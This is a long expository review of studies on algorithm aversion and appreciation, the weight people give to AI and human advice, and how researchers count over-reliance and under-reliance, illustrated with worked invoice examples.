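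The average of the three scores is 0.68, so copying the advice every time would have been worse than answering 50% every time. If Tesla had delivered 3,771 more cars, the advice on that event would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08. Ignoring the advice clearly hurt people only on the photograph, where the advice was one pound off. The experiment is good evidence that experienced forecasters take less advice, but weaker evidence that this is a mistake. Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because the professionals differed from the online workers in more than experience. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

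### More weight than a person, and still too little

Algorithm appreciation compares how much people rely on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm with how much they rely on advice labelled as coming from a person. It does not measure whether they rely on the advice as much as it deserves. Logg and colleagues show the difference in a further experiment, in which 671 people did a visual estimation task. One group learned that their advice came from one person picked at random from 314 earlier participants, and the other that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314.

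The participants had no reason to think they were better or worse than the earlier ones, so they should have weighed every opinion equally, including their own. With one adviser, that means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. With an average of 314 opinions, it means a weight of 314/315, or almost 1.

People gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, a difference of 0.10. Both weights were below the best ones, by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm. To see how much accuracy this loses, suppose that everyone's own guesses are typically off by 20 pounds, that all the errors are unrelated, and that everyone gives advice the average weight.

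| Adviser | Best weight | Weight people gave | Typical error at that weight | Typical error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.50 | 0.24 | 15.9 pounds | 14.1 pounds |
| Algorithm averaging 314 people | 0.997 | 0.34 | 13.2 pounds | 1.1 pounds |

People end up more accurate with the algorithm than with the other person, but they miss far more of the available improvement. Real crowds don't get within 1.1 pounds, because people share some errors. But a shared error would add the same amount to every squared error in the table, so the order would stay the same.

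The same participants in the same experiment can therefore prefer algorithms to people and still rely too little on algorithms. The gap between the labels doesn't show whether a group relies too little or too much on both advisers. If the algorithm had been worse than a random person, the same 0.10 gap would have been a mistake.

### Harder tasks and bad advice

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three experiments with about 1,500 people to examine when the label on advice matters most. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, saw advice, and estimated again. The advice supposedly came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. Some photographs were easy to estimate and others difficult.

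In Experiment 1, each participant saw only one of the labels, and in Experiment 2 each saw both. The advice in both experiments was the true number. In Experiment 3, it was the true number for half the questions and twice the true number for the rest. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how much further people moved towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

| Experiment | Extra weight for the algorithm, easy photographs | Further extra weight, difficult photographs |
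|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The difficulty effect is small but about the same size in all three experiments. People also gave more weight to advice from either source when the photograph was difficult, and this effect was larger (0.13 to 0.15 in Experiment 1). That was sensible, because their own guesses were worse on those photographs. Whether they should have increased the weight further for the algorithm depends on whether crowds' accuracy falls more than algorithms' on difficult photographs, and the participants had no evidence about that. Logg and colleagues had found no link between how difficult people thought the photograph task was and how much weight they gave the advice, but they used one photograph and asked people to rate the difficulty, whereas Bogert and colleagues varied the difficulty themselves.

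In the first two experiments, following the advice could only help, so appreciation made people more accurate. Experiment 3 also included bad advice. People gave it less weight than good advice, by about 11 percentage points when it came from the crowd and just over 14 when it came from the algorithm, though the difference between these two reductions was barely distinguishable from zero. Nothing on the screen marked the bad advice as wrong, so people could only have noticed it by comparing it with their own impression of the photograph. Overall, they still gave slightly more weight to advice labelled as coming from the algorithm, and when the advice was double the true number, that extra weight usually made their answers worse.

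### Measuring reliance on generative AI

Chatbots make the label test harder to run, because an AI and a person rarely give the same advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 study of how people revise their beliefs, found that human judgements and AI recommendations on its task were only weakly correlated. To hold the advice constant, it suggests deceiving participants about the source or selecting human advisers whose recommendations happen to match the AI's. It also plots data that Vodrahalli and colleagues collected in 2022, in which people revised their answers in much the same way whether the advice was labelled as human or AI. Appreciation therefore doesn't appear in every label experiment.

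Most of the recent experiments measure how far people move towards advice they know comes from an AI, without comparing labels. The tasks often have answers that aren't a single number.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. All the participants were in workplace plans that require members to make this kind of choice. They saw each product's past returns and risk, chose a portfolio, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. They received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won, based on the simulated returns of their final portfolio.

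The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo produced the aggressive one, which put 30% in one of the riskiest products, and GPT-4o produced the more cautious one. Both were frontier OpenAI models when the experiment ran in spring 2024. Half the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation.

A portfolio has eleven numbers, so the researchers had to extend the weight of advice. Suppose there are only three products, and Ana starts with 100% in the first. The AI recommends 50%, 50% and 0%, and she ends with 70%, 10% and 20%. The calculation goes like this:

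1. The AI's suggested changes are −50, +50 and 0.
2. Ana's own changes are −30, +10 and +20.
3. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up gives 1,500 + 500 + 0 = 2,000.
4. Multiplying the AI's list by itself in the same way gives 5,000.
5. Her weight of advice is 2,000/5,000, or 0.4.

The 20% she put in the third product doesn't add to her weight, because the AI didn't suggest it. When there is only one number to choose, the same calculation gives the ordinary weight of advice.

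Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. The average weight was 0.41 across all participants. About a fifth changed nothing and had a weight of 0, while the rest typically moved about halfway, with an average weight of 0.51.

Some people might have changed their portfolios on a second look even without advice, and the experiment had no group without advice to measure how many. The weight of advice would count some of those changes as following the AI. Choi and colleagues' second measure avoids this problem by comparing the two randomly assigned groups, which both had a second look. It places each portfolio on a line from the cautious recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). The groups' final portfolios would be 1 apart if everyone had copied their recommendation and 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. They were 0.37 apart,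 with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.43. The explanations made no detectable difference.

Participants who received the aggressive advice ended with noticeably riskier portfolios, which matters for pensions. But the result doesn't show algorithm appreciation, since nobody received advice from a human. It doesn't show over-reliance either, since a pension portfolio has no correct answer, and neither group got a detectably better return for the risk it took.

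After making their final choice, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Some may have given this answer to justify the choice they had already made.

Researchers can also let people talk to an adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with either a large language model or another person, then made a final decision about a donation. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the two groups' donations didn't differ from each other or from those of people who had no adviser.

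The AI gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often than the human advisers did, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The label was also unreliable, since only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had. The results for donations and most ratings stayed the same when the analysis included only people who believed the label.

When the advice is a piece of writing, there may be no distance to measure between it and a person's answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) instead measured reliance by how similar a participant's text was to the AI's. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a team retreat. In the first study, 200 people could request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300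 people would see one.

Similarity between a person's plan and the AI's can overstate reliance, because two people planning a camping trip will both mention a tent. The weight of advice avoids this problem by recording a person's first answer before they see the advice. Researchers can estimate how much overlap to expect by comparing the AI's plan with plans from people who never saw it, but they still can't tell how much any one person took from the AI. Colombatto and colleagues therefore also checked quality, by deleting a key planning step from each AI plan before showing it. People who used the AI wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check its output thoroughly and missed key information.

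## Why some studies find aversion and others appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion, and Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation. Both results can be true, because the two teams set up the comparison differently. Five design choices can move a result one way or the other:

| Design choice | Pushes towards aversion | Pushes towards appreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | People watch the algorithm make mistakes | People see no mistakes |
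| Rival | An expert, or the participants themselves | Another ordinary participant |
| Task | Seems personal or a matter of taste | Seems to have a measurable answer |
| Role | The algorithm replaces the human | The algorithm only advises |
| Outcome | Feelings about the adviser | Judgements of its competence |

The first two matter even when the task stays the same. On the airline-passenger task, which both teams used, having participants choose between the algorithm and themselves, rather than another participant, lowered the algorithm's share of the bets at least as much as showing them its mistakes did.

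### How researchers describe the human and the algorithm

*Who is the Expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021) compared how earlier studies described the human and the algorithm to participants. In studies that found aversion, the human was often a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", and the algorithm was often just "an algorithm" or "a computer program". In studies that found appreciation, the human was usually another participant. Bigman and Gray found both results in one series of experiments on moral decisions. People preferred a compassionate doctor to a computer system without compassion, but they preferred the computer system when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%.

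Hou and Jung then produced both aversion and appreciation. Online workers answered questions on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another, then saw a suggestion and answered again. The survey software created every suggestion by adding a random number between 6 and 9 to the worker's first answer or subtracting it, so only the description of the adviser differed.

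| | Human adviser | Algorithm | Weight on human's advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Another online worker who had outscored most earlier participants | An AI that had outscored most earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Experiment 2 | A group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity | An algorithm that combined several online workers' answers | 0.58 | 0.45 |

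The algorithm in Experiment 2 closely resembles the one in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, which also combined earlier participants' answers. People favoured the algorithm in the photograph experiment, where the alternative was those same participants, but not in Experiment 2, where it was a group of experts.

In a third experiment, each of 129 people received suggestions from one human adviser and one algorithm, out of six possible descriptions:

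| Description | Weight on its advice |
|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 |
| AI that had outscored most people | 0.61 |
| Computer picked at random | 0.56 |
| Algorithm combining workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Person picked at random | 0.44 |
| Online worker who had outscored most people | 0.41 |

Across all the descriptions, people gave algorithms a weight of 0.56 and humans 0.52, a gap that could be due to chance. Comparing only the AI with the online worker would have shown appreciation, while comparing only the combining algorithm with the experts would have shown aversion. Weights also varied more across the human descriptions (a range of 0.28) than across the algorithmic ones (0.10).

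A weakness of these experiments is that Hou and Jung kept only 212 of the 648 people they recruited, after applying preset rules meant to remove careless answers. One rule removed anyone who had a weight below −0.5 or above 1.5 on any question, and 62 of the first 120 people broke it. Because the suggestions were so close to people's first answers, a slip of 4 points could break this rule, so it may have removed people who were merely imprecise.

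The suggestions were also worthless because they were random shifts of people's own answers and added no information about the truth. The best weight for every adviser was therefore 0, though participants had no way to know this. Both the appreciation in Experiment 1 and the aversion in Experiment 2 were thus differences between two amounts of unwarranted reliance.

### Tasks that seem objective or subjective

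Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarised six experiments with more than 56,000 people on how the task affects trust in algorithms. In one, the researchers showed people adverts for advice from a human or an algorithm and recorded how many clicked. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human adviser and 0.5% on the algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treated as equal.

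Castelo and colleagues think people see algorithms as good at logic but poor at anything that needs feeling or intuition. To test this, they asked people to predict a stock index. Some first read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap almost vanished (0.40 against 0.36) among people who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

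The researchers recommend such descriptions to companies that want customers to use algorithms. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* gives the example of a Facebook advert claiming that "objective, quantifiable data" is the best way to choose whom to date. The advert drew more clicks than a neutral one for the same algorithm. It didn't make the dating advice better, so by Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, any trust it added was unwarranted.

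The gap in clicks on dating advice does not meet the strict definition of algorithm aversion either, because nobody knows whether the algorithm chose partners as well as the human adviser did. People may also have wanted to talk to someone.

### Medicine and the feeling of being a special case

In medical studies, researchers can tell participants how accurate the human and the AI are. In the experiments in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), people were less likely to use care from an AI than from a human, and they would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than the other way round. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about a patient. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual, which supports this explanation. The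 effect of this worry disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when people were choosing for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

The worry has some basis. An AI can be right for 87% of patients but wrong for most patients with a rare condition, just as an AI that does well on typed invoices can fail on Ana's handwritten ones. But a doctor's average accuracy can mislead in the same way, so a patient needs some reason to think the AI's average is more misleading.

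In three of the experiments, people compared two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. One provider was always human. The other was either a second human or an AI, and was sometimes more accurate. These are the average ratings when the AI was the more accurate provider, with numbers above 4 showing a preference for the AI:

| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
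|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it performed better. They based this on the finding that people preferred a better AI less strongly than a better human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) objected in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that people still preferred the AI in all six cases.

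Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In their account, people prefer a human provider, other things being equal, but a large enough advantage in accuracy or price can outweigh that preference. In an experiment they cite, people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). Provider type influenced their choices most, with accuracy a close second. However, that ranking depends on the range of accuracies offered, and accuracy would probably have mattered more if it had ranged from 60% to 95%.

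The two sides agree about the data but disagree about the comparison. Pezzo and Beckstead compare ratings with the midpoint of the scale, while Longoni and colleagues compare the AI provider with a second human. The first comparison is needed to tell which provider patients will choose, and the second to tell whether the label "AI" lowers a provider's appeal.

### Sorting 163 studies by capability and personalisation

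Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain the mixed results. They predicted appreciation only when people think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task has to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise, they predicted aversion.

They tested this with a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. A group of coders rated the tasks on both questions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. The tasks fell into 93 types, which the researchers call decision contexts.

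Each result is Cohen's *d*, the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the typical spread of responses. Positive values mean people preferred the AI. If the typical spread on a seven-point scale is 1.5 points, a *d* of −0.5 means the AI's average rating was 0.75 points lower than the human's.

In the main analysis, *d* was 0.27 for tasks on which the AI seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary. It was −0.50 for all other tasks combined. The researchers also repeated the analysis in several ways, which give separate figures for the four groups:

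| Group of tasks | Split at the median ratings | Without 8 outliers | Without lower-quality studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable, task impersonal | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| AI seems more capable, task personal | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| AI seems less capable, task personal | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| AI seems less capable, task impersonal | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

Only the first group has a positive average, whichever way the researchers run the analysis. The last group's average is the least stable. MIT Sloan's examples are predicting a product's sales for the first group, recommending films for the second, and running an experiment on human participants for the last.

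Perceived capability seems to be the more reliable of the two explanations. When Qin and colleagues replaced personalisation with a rating of how emotional each task was, only capability separated the studies. Where the AI seemed less capable, the average effect was still about −0.5, whether the task was more or less emotional. Where it seemed more capable, the averages were 0.07 and 0.18, neither clearly different from zero.

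Effects vary widely around these averages. With the median split, the researchers expect 80% of new studies in the first group, the tasks supposedly ideal for AI, to have a true effect between −0.26 and 0.66. If the effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer the human in about three in ten of these studies. The corresponding range for the last group is −1.87 to 0.46.

The spread may be partly because the coders rated tasks, while participants were responding to particular advisers. Hou and Jung's first two experiments, both included in the analysis, used the same questions, but one found appreciation and the other aversion. A rating of the task alone would put both in the same group.

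The coders' ratings are also opinions, and they aren't the participants' own. Coders and participants probably share many beliefs about what computers do well, so the ratings can predict preferences even where those beliefs are wrong. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) names fraud detection as a task for which people tend to favour AI. Ana's colleagues might likewise favour an AI that checks invoices, even if it were right only 55% of the time.

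Public summaries of this research can leave out how accuracy affects people's preferences. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release about the meta-analysis, gives skin cancer as a case where patients often prefer human doctors even if an AI is more accurate. But in Longoni and colleagues' experiment on skin cancer screening, people preferred the more accurate AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) had already warned of this kind of miscitation.

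### A small average aversion that is shrinking

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average *d* of −0.21, a small preference for humans. They expect 95% of new results to fall between −1.20 and 0.78, so about a third of new studies should find that people prefer the AI.

The average partly reflects which comparisons researchers chose to run. About 81% of the results compare the AI with a human expert, and for those Zehnle and colleagues estimate a *d* of −0.27. For comparisons with a non-expert, they estimate 0.01. If half the results had come from each kind of comparison, the average would have been about −0.13, even if people's attitudes to AI were the same.

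The AI's role matters about as much. *d* was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. This agrees with Longoni and colleagues' finding about AI that only supports a doctor, and with the experiments in which people accepted a model once they could adjust its forecasts. But whether a task was objective or subjective made no detectable difference (−0.19 against −0.26), so this evidence supports Castelo and colleagues' explanation less strongly than their own experiments did.

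Aversion has also fallen over time:

| When the study came out | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 |

In the latest period, judgements of the AI's competence show no aversion (0.02), but feelings about it (−0.17) and behaviour towards it (−0.19) are still slightly negative. People may be becoming more favourable towards AI, AI may have improved, or researchers may be testing different tasks and comparing AI with different alternatives.

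The data for "2020 onwards" end in 2023. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. Neither average therefore shows how people regard the chatbots they use now. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a more recent preregistered online experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The experiment found no evidence of aversion in these evaluations when objective and subjective questions were taken together.

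Zehnle and colleagues also report that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but no single feature of realism makes a detectable difference. Aversion was slightly weaker when people had money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers recorded behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), and slightly stronger in field settings and when people saw more than text. The claim about realism depends on combining these features, and it is less secure than the trend over time.

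### Where the two meta-analyses disagree

Researchers can measure what people feel or what they do, and the choice can change the result even within one experiment. In the conversations about a donation, only people's ratings favoured the AI. The meta-analyses don't settle which kind of outcome favours AI more. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion in behaviour, though the difference could be due to chance.

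Qin and colleagues found people more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms without a body, but Zehnle and colleagues found robots to be by far the least popular form of AI (*d* = −0.83). That estimate comes from only 13 of the 440 results. Both teams found that AI fares worse when the same people respond to both the AI and the human.

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes is the best-known cause of algorithm aversion, but neither team lists it among the factors it tested. Their analyses therefore don't measure how much of the difference between studies comes from it.

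### What a pooled preference shows about warranted confidence

An average preference can help predict where people will accept an AI. It can't show whether they are right to. Imagine two sets of ten studies, each with five tasks on which the human is more accurate and five on which the AI is:

| | *d* when the human is more accurate | *d* when the AI is more accurate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
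| First set | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second set | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

People always prefer the better adviser in the first set and the worse one in the second. A meta-analysis that ignored the advisers' accuracy would report the same small aversion for both sets.

Zehnle and colleagues come closest to testing for this, because they recorded, where they could, how the AI's performance compared with the human's. They found a *d* of −0.53 when the AI was worse, −0.23 when it was equally good, and −0.11 when it was better. The preference for the human therefore weakens as the AI improves. It doesn't seem to weaken enough, since people who care only about accuracy should prefer the AI when it is better, which would make *d* positive.

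People may care about more than accuracy. Antoniou separates two reasons for avoiding an algorithm: believing that it is less able and disliking having to choose it. Evidence about accuracy can show only the belief to be mistaken. A patient who accepts that an AI is slightly more accurate but still wants a doctor she can talk to has warranted confidence in the AI, yet a study would count her choice as aversion.

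Evidence on how well the AI performed relative to the human is also limited. Zehnle and colleagues lack this comparison for 275 of their 440 results. Only 137 results come from cases where the AI was at least as good as the human, which the strict definition of algorithm aversion requires.

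## Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance and under-reliance are mistakes, unlike a preference for a human adviser. To count these mistakes, researchers have to decide which wrong answers to blame on the advice, and teams do this differently.

### Eight outcomes and three schemes

In a judge–advisor trial, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, so a trial has eight possible outcomes. In their review of 22 papers, Raees and Papangelis found three schemes for classifying these outcomes. Ten papers followed the *traditional* scheme, which grew out of research on trust. Another ten followed the *appropriateness* scheme, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The other two followed the *dominance* scheme, which Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) proposed in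 *AI Shall Have No Dominion*.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
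| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

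In the traditional column, the top four labels are the same as the bottom four because the first answer makes no difference, so researchers who use this scheme don't need to ask for one. But if Ana thinks a fraudulent invoice is genuine and the AI then agrees with her, she counts as over-relying on the AI, even if she barely read its advice.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the first answer and the advice agree. If Ana gives the same answer before and after the AI agrees with her, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she drops an answer that she and the AI shared, she has relied on neither. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of an AI and a doctor who would have been wrong anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses the other four outcomes and gives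 the same warning about cases of agreement.

Cabitza and colleagues study *dominance*, the influence an AI can have on people's judgement, and label all eight outcomes by whether the result was good or bad. Some of their labels differ from ordinary usage. They call accepting a right correction "beneficial over-reliance", although over-reliance usually means accepting wrong advice. They also call the good side of dominance "algorithm appreciation", which is not what Logg and colleagues meant by the term.

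The table works best for questions with two options, where two wrong answers are always the same answer. Ten of the 22 papers used questions with more options. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is C, Ana first picks A, and the AI recommends B. If she keeps A, she has rejected wrong advice, yet this traditionally counts as over-reliance because the advice and her final answer are both wrong. If she switches to B, she has followed wrong advice, but the appropriateness scheme has no label for this because her first answer was also wrong.

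### One hundred invoices

Suppose Ana and an AI each judge 100 invoices as genuine or fraudulent, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's first answer right | 58 | 12 |
| Ana's first answer wrong | 22 | 8 |

Ana gets 70 right on her own and the AI gets 80. They disagree on 34 invoices, and the AI is right on 22 of those. Ana accepts the AI's answer on 18 of those 22 and keeps her own right answer on 9 of the other 12. With the 58 that both got right, she ends with 58 + 18 + 9 = 85 right answers, more than she or the AI would get alone.

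The next table shows how the common metrics describe Ana's performance, and how many of the 22 papers reported each one.

| Metric | Calculation | Ana | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all decisions | 85/100 = 85% | 16 |
| Over-reliance (traditional) | Wrong final answers after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Right corrections accepted ÷ right corrections offered | 18/22 = 82% | 10 |
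| Relative self-reliance | Wrong advice resisted ÷ wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer | 9/12 = 75% | 9 |
| Under-reliance (traditional) | Wrong final answers after right advice ÷ all right advice | 4/80 = 5% | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 87/100 = 87% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ disagreements | 21/34 = 62% | 7 |
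| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ disagreements | 27/34 = 79% | 5 |

(Raees and Papangelis give eight papers for the switch fraction in their text, but list seven in their table. The 13 papers on over-reliance don't all use the traditional formula.)

Accuracy is the most common metric, and Ana's 85% is good, but it doesn't show how she reached it. The agreement and switch fractions don't show this either. Suppose Ben gives the same first answers as Ana and also switches on 21 of the 34 disagreements, but picks them at random. His agreement and switch fractions are the same as hers. In those disagreements, he accepts on average 13.6 of the AI's correct suggestions and rejects 4.6 of its wrong ones, so he ends with about 76 right answers.

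| What the person does | Right answers | Over-reliance (traditional) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 70 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Switches on 21 disagreements at random (Ben) | About 76 | 77% | 62% | 38% |
| Switches on 21 disagreements, mostly the right ones (Ana) | 85 | 55% | 82% | 75% |

Ben does better than he would alone, but worse than if he had copied the AI every time. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person improves on the AI only if they reject more wrong advice than right corrections. Ana rejects 9 pieces of wrong advice and 4 right corrections, so she beats the AI by 5. Ben rejects about 4.6 and 8.4.

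Ana could fail this test later without changing how she treats the advice. Suppose an update makes the AI right on 8 of the 12 invoices that only Ana used to get right, raising its score to 88. On the other 4, its wrong advice still contradicts her. If she still resists three quarters of that advice and still rejects 4 right corrections, she gains 3 invoices over the AI and loses 4, so she ends with 87, one fewer than the AI.

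Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) also argue for measuring more than agreement. In *Under what influence*, they developed measures of how much an AI changes people's decisions. They found that people deciding about MRI scans stuck to their own first judgements so much that they lost some of the AI's potential benefit, and that agreement scores did not show this.

### Why Ana's over-reliance rate is 55%

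The AI is wrong on 20 invoices, and Ana's final answer is wrong on 11 of those, which gives the 55%. But she had already made 8 of those 11 mistakes before she saw the AI's advice, which matched her answers. On the other 3, the advice led her to change a right answer to a wrong one.

The 8 shared mistakes also explain why a person who never switches has an over-reliance rate of 40%. She would have had the same rate with the AI turned off. To bring it below 40%, she would have to change an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

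Even researchers who count only the 3 right answers that Ana gave up can report very different rates, depending on what they divide by.

| What researchers count | What they divide it by | Ana's over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 wrong final answers after wrong advice | 20 pieces of wrong advice | 55% |
| 3 right first answers given up | 12 cases in which only Ana was right at first | 25% |
| 3 right first answers given up | 34 disagreements | 9% |
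| 3 right first answers given up | 100 decisions | 3% |

Raees and Papangelis use two of these definitions in the same review. In the main text, they describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but their appendix formula divides the number of right answers people gave up by the number of all initial disagreements, which would give Ana 9%. The 25% is 100% minus her relative self-reliance.

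Medical researchers often use the narrower count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about AI advice in pathology, cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues that recommends counting *negative consultations*, in which a person gives up a right judgement because of a wrong recommendation. Ana had 3 of these. This count isolates the harm the advice did, if she wouldn't have changed those answers anyway on a second look.

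The narrow count can still miss some harm. Suppose Ana marks a fraudulent invoice as genuine but, being unsure, plans to phone the supplier. The AI agrees with her, so she doesn't phone. Without the AI she would have found the fraud, but the appropriateness scheme has no label for this outcome because her first answer was already wrong. Confidence ratings before and after the advice would show whether the AI's agreement made her more confident. To find out whether it stopped her from checking, a researcher would need to let people check and compare how often they do with and without advice.

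### When the best policy has a high over-reliance rate

If Ana couldn't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, her best policy would be to follow it every time, because it is right on 22 of the 34 disagreements. She would score 80, with a traditional over-reliance rate of 100%. If she followed it on only a share *p* of the disagreements, picked at random, she would accept 22*p* right corrections and give up 12*p* right answers:

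**right answers = 70 + 22p − 12p = 70 + 10p**

**over-reliance rate = (8 + 12p)/20**

Both rise as *p* rises. Each right answer she gains adds 6 percentage points to her over-reliance rate, so lowering that rate by making her generally more sceptical also makes her less accurate.

Schemmer and colleagues reach the same conclusion for errors that have no recognisable pattern. People should then always follow the AI if it is better than they are on average, and never follow it if it is worse. But Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so someone who always follows the AI doesn't qualify, even when she has no better policy. "Inappropriate" would then describe the task or the interface, not a mistake by the person.

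A person who can spot some of the AI's errors may still be right to accept others, as Guo and colleagues' ideal chooser does. If Ana couldn't tell the 3 wrong recommendations she accepted from the 18 right ones, she could avoid them only by rejecting all 21. Her relative self-reliance would rise from 75% to 100%, but her right answers would fall from 85 to 70.

These comparisons assume that every mistake costs the same. If approving a fraudulent invoice costs ten times as much as delaying a genuine one, Ana should overrule the AI on some invoices it has marked as genuine, even though it is probably right. The usual metrics count both kinds of mistake equally, so a researcher would need to add up the costs separately.

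### Telling discrimination from reluctance

Relative AI reliance is the share of right corrections a person accepts, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong corrections she rejects. If she switches at random, she accepts both kinds at about the same rate, so the two measures should add up to about 100%. Ben's are 62% and 38%, which add up to 100%. Ana's are 82% and 75%, which add up to 157%, because she accepts right corrections 57 percentage points more often than wrong ones, a difference that serves as a simple measure of discrimination.

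It changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people online to judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice, and paid 12 cents for each right answer. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. (The analysis left out one person.)

| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right corrections accepted minus wrong ones accepted |
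|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.5 points |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 8.3 points |

People who saw only the advice accepted 29.6% of right corrections and 28.1% of wrong ones, almost the same share. They resisted 71.9% of the wrong corrections because they resisted most corrections. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% as a sign that these people were good at telling when the advice was wrong.

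The people who saw highlighted words did somewhat better. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so their gap of 8.3 points is only just distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two groups' gaps could be due to chance. Weak discrimination is unsurprising on this task, since people are barely better than guessing at spotting fake hotel reviews.

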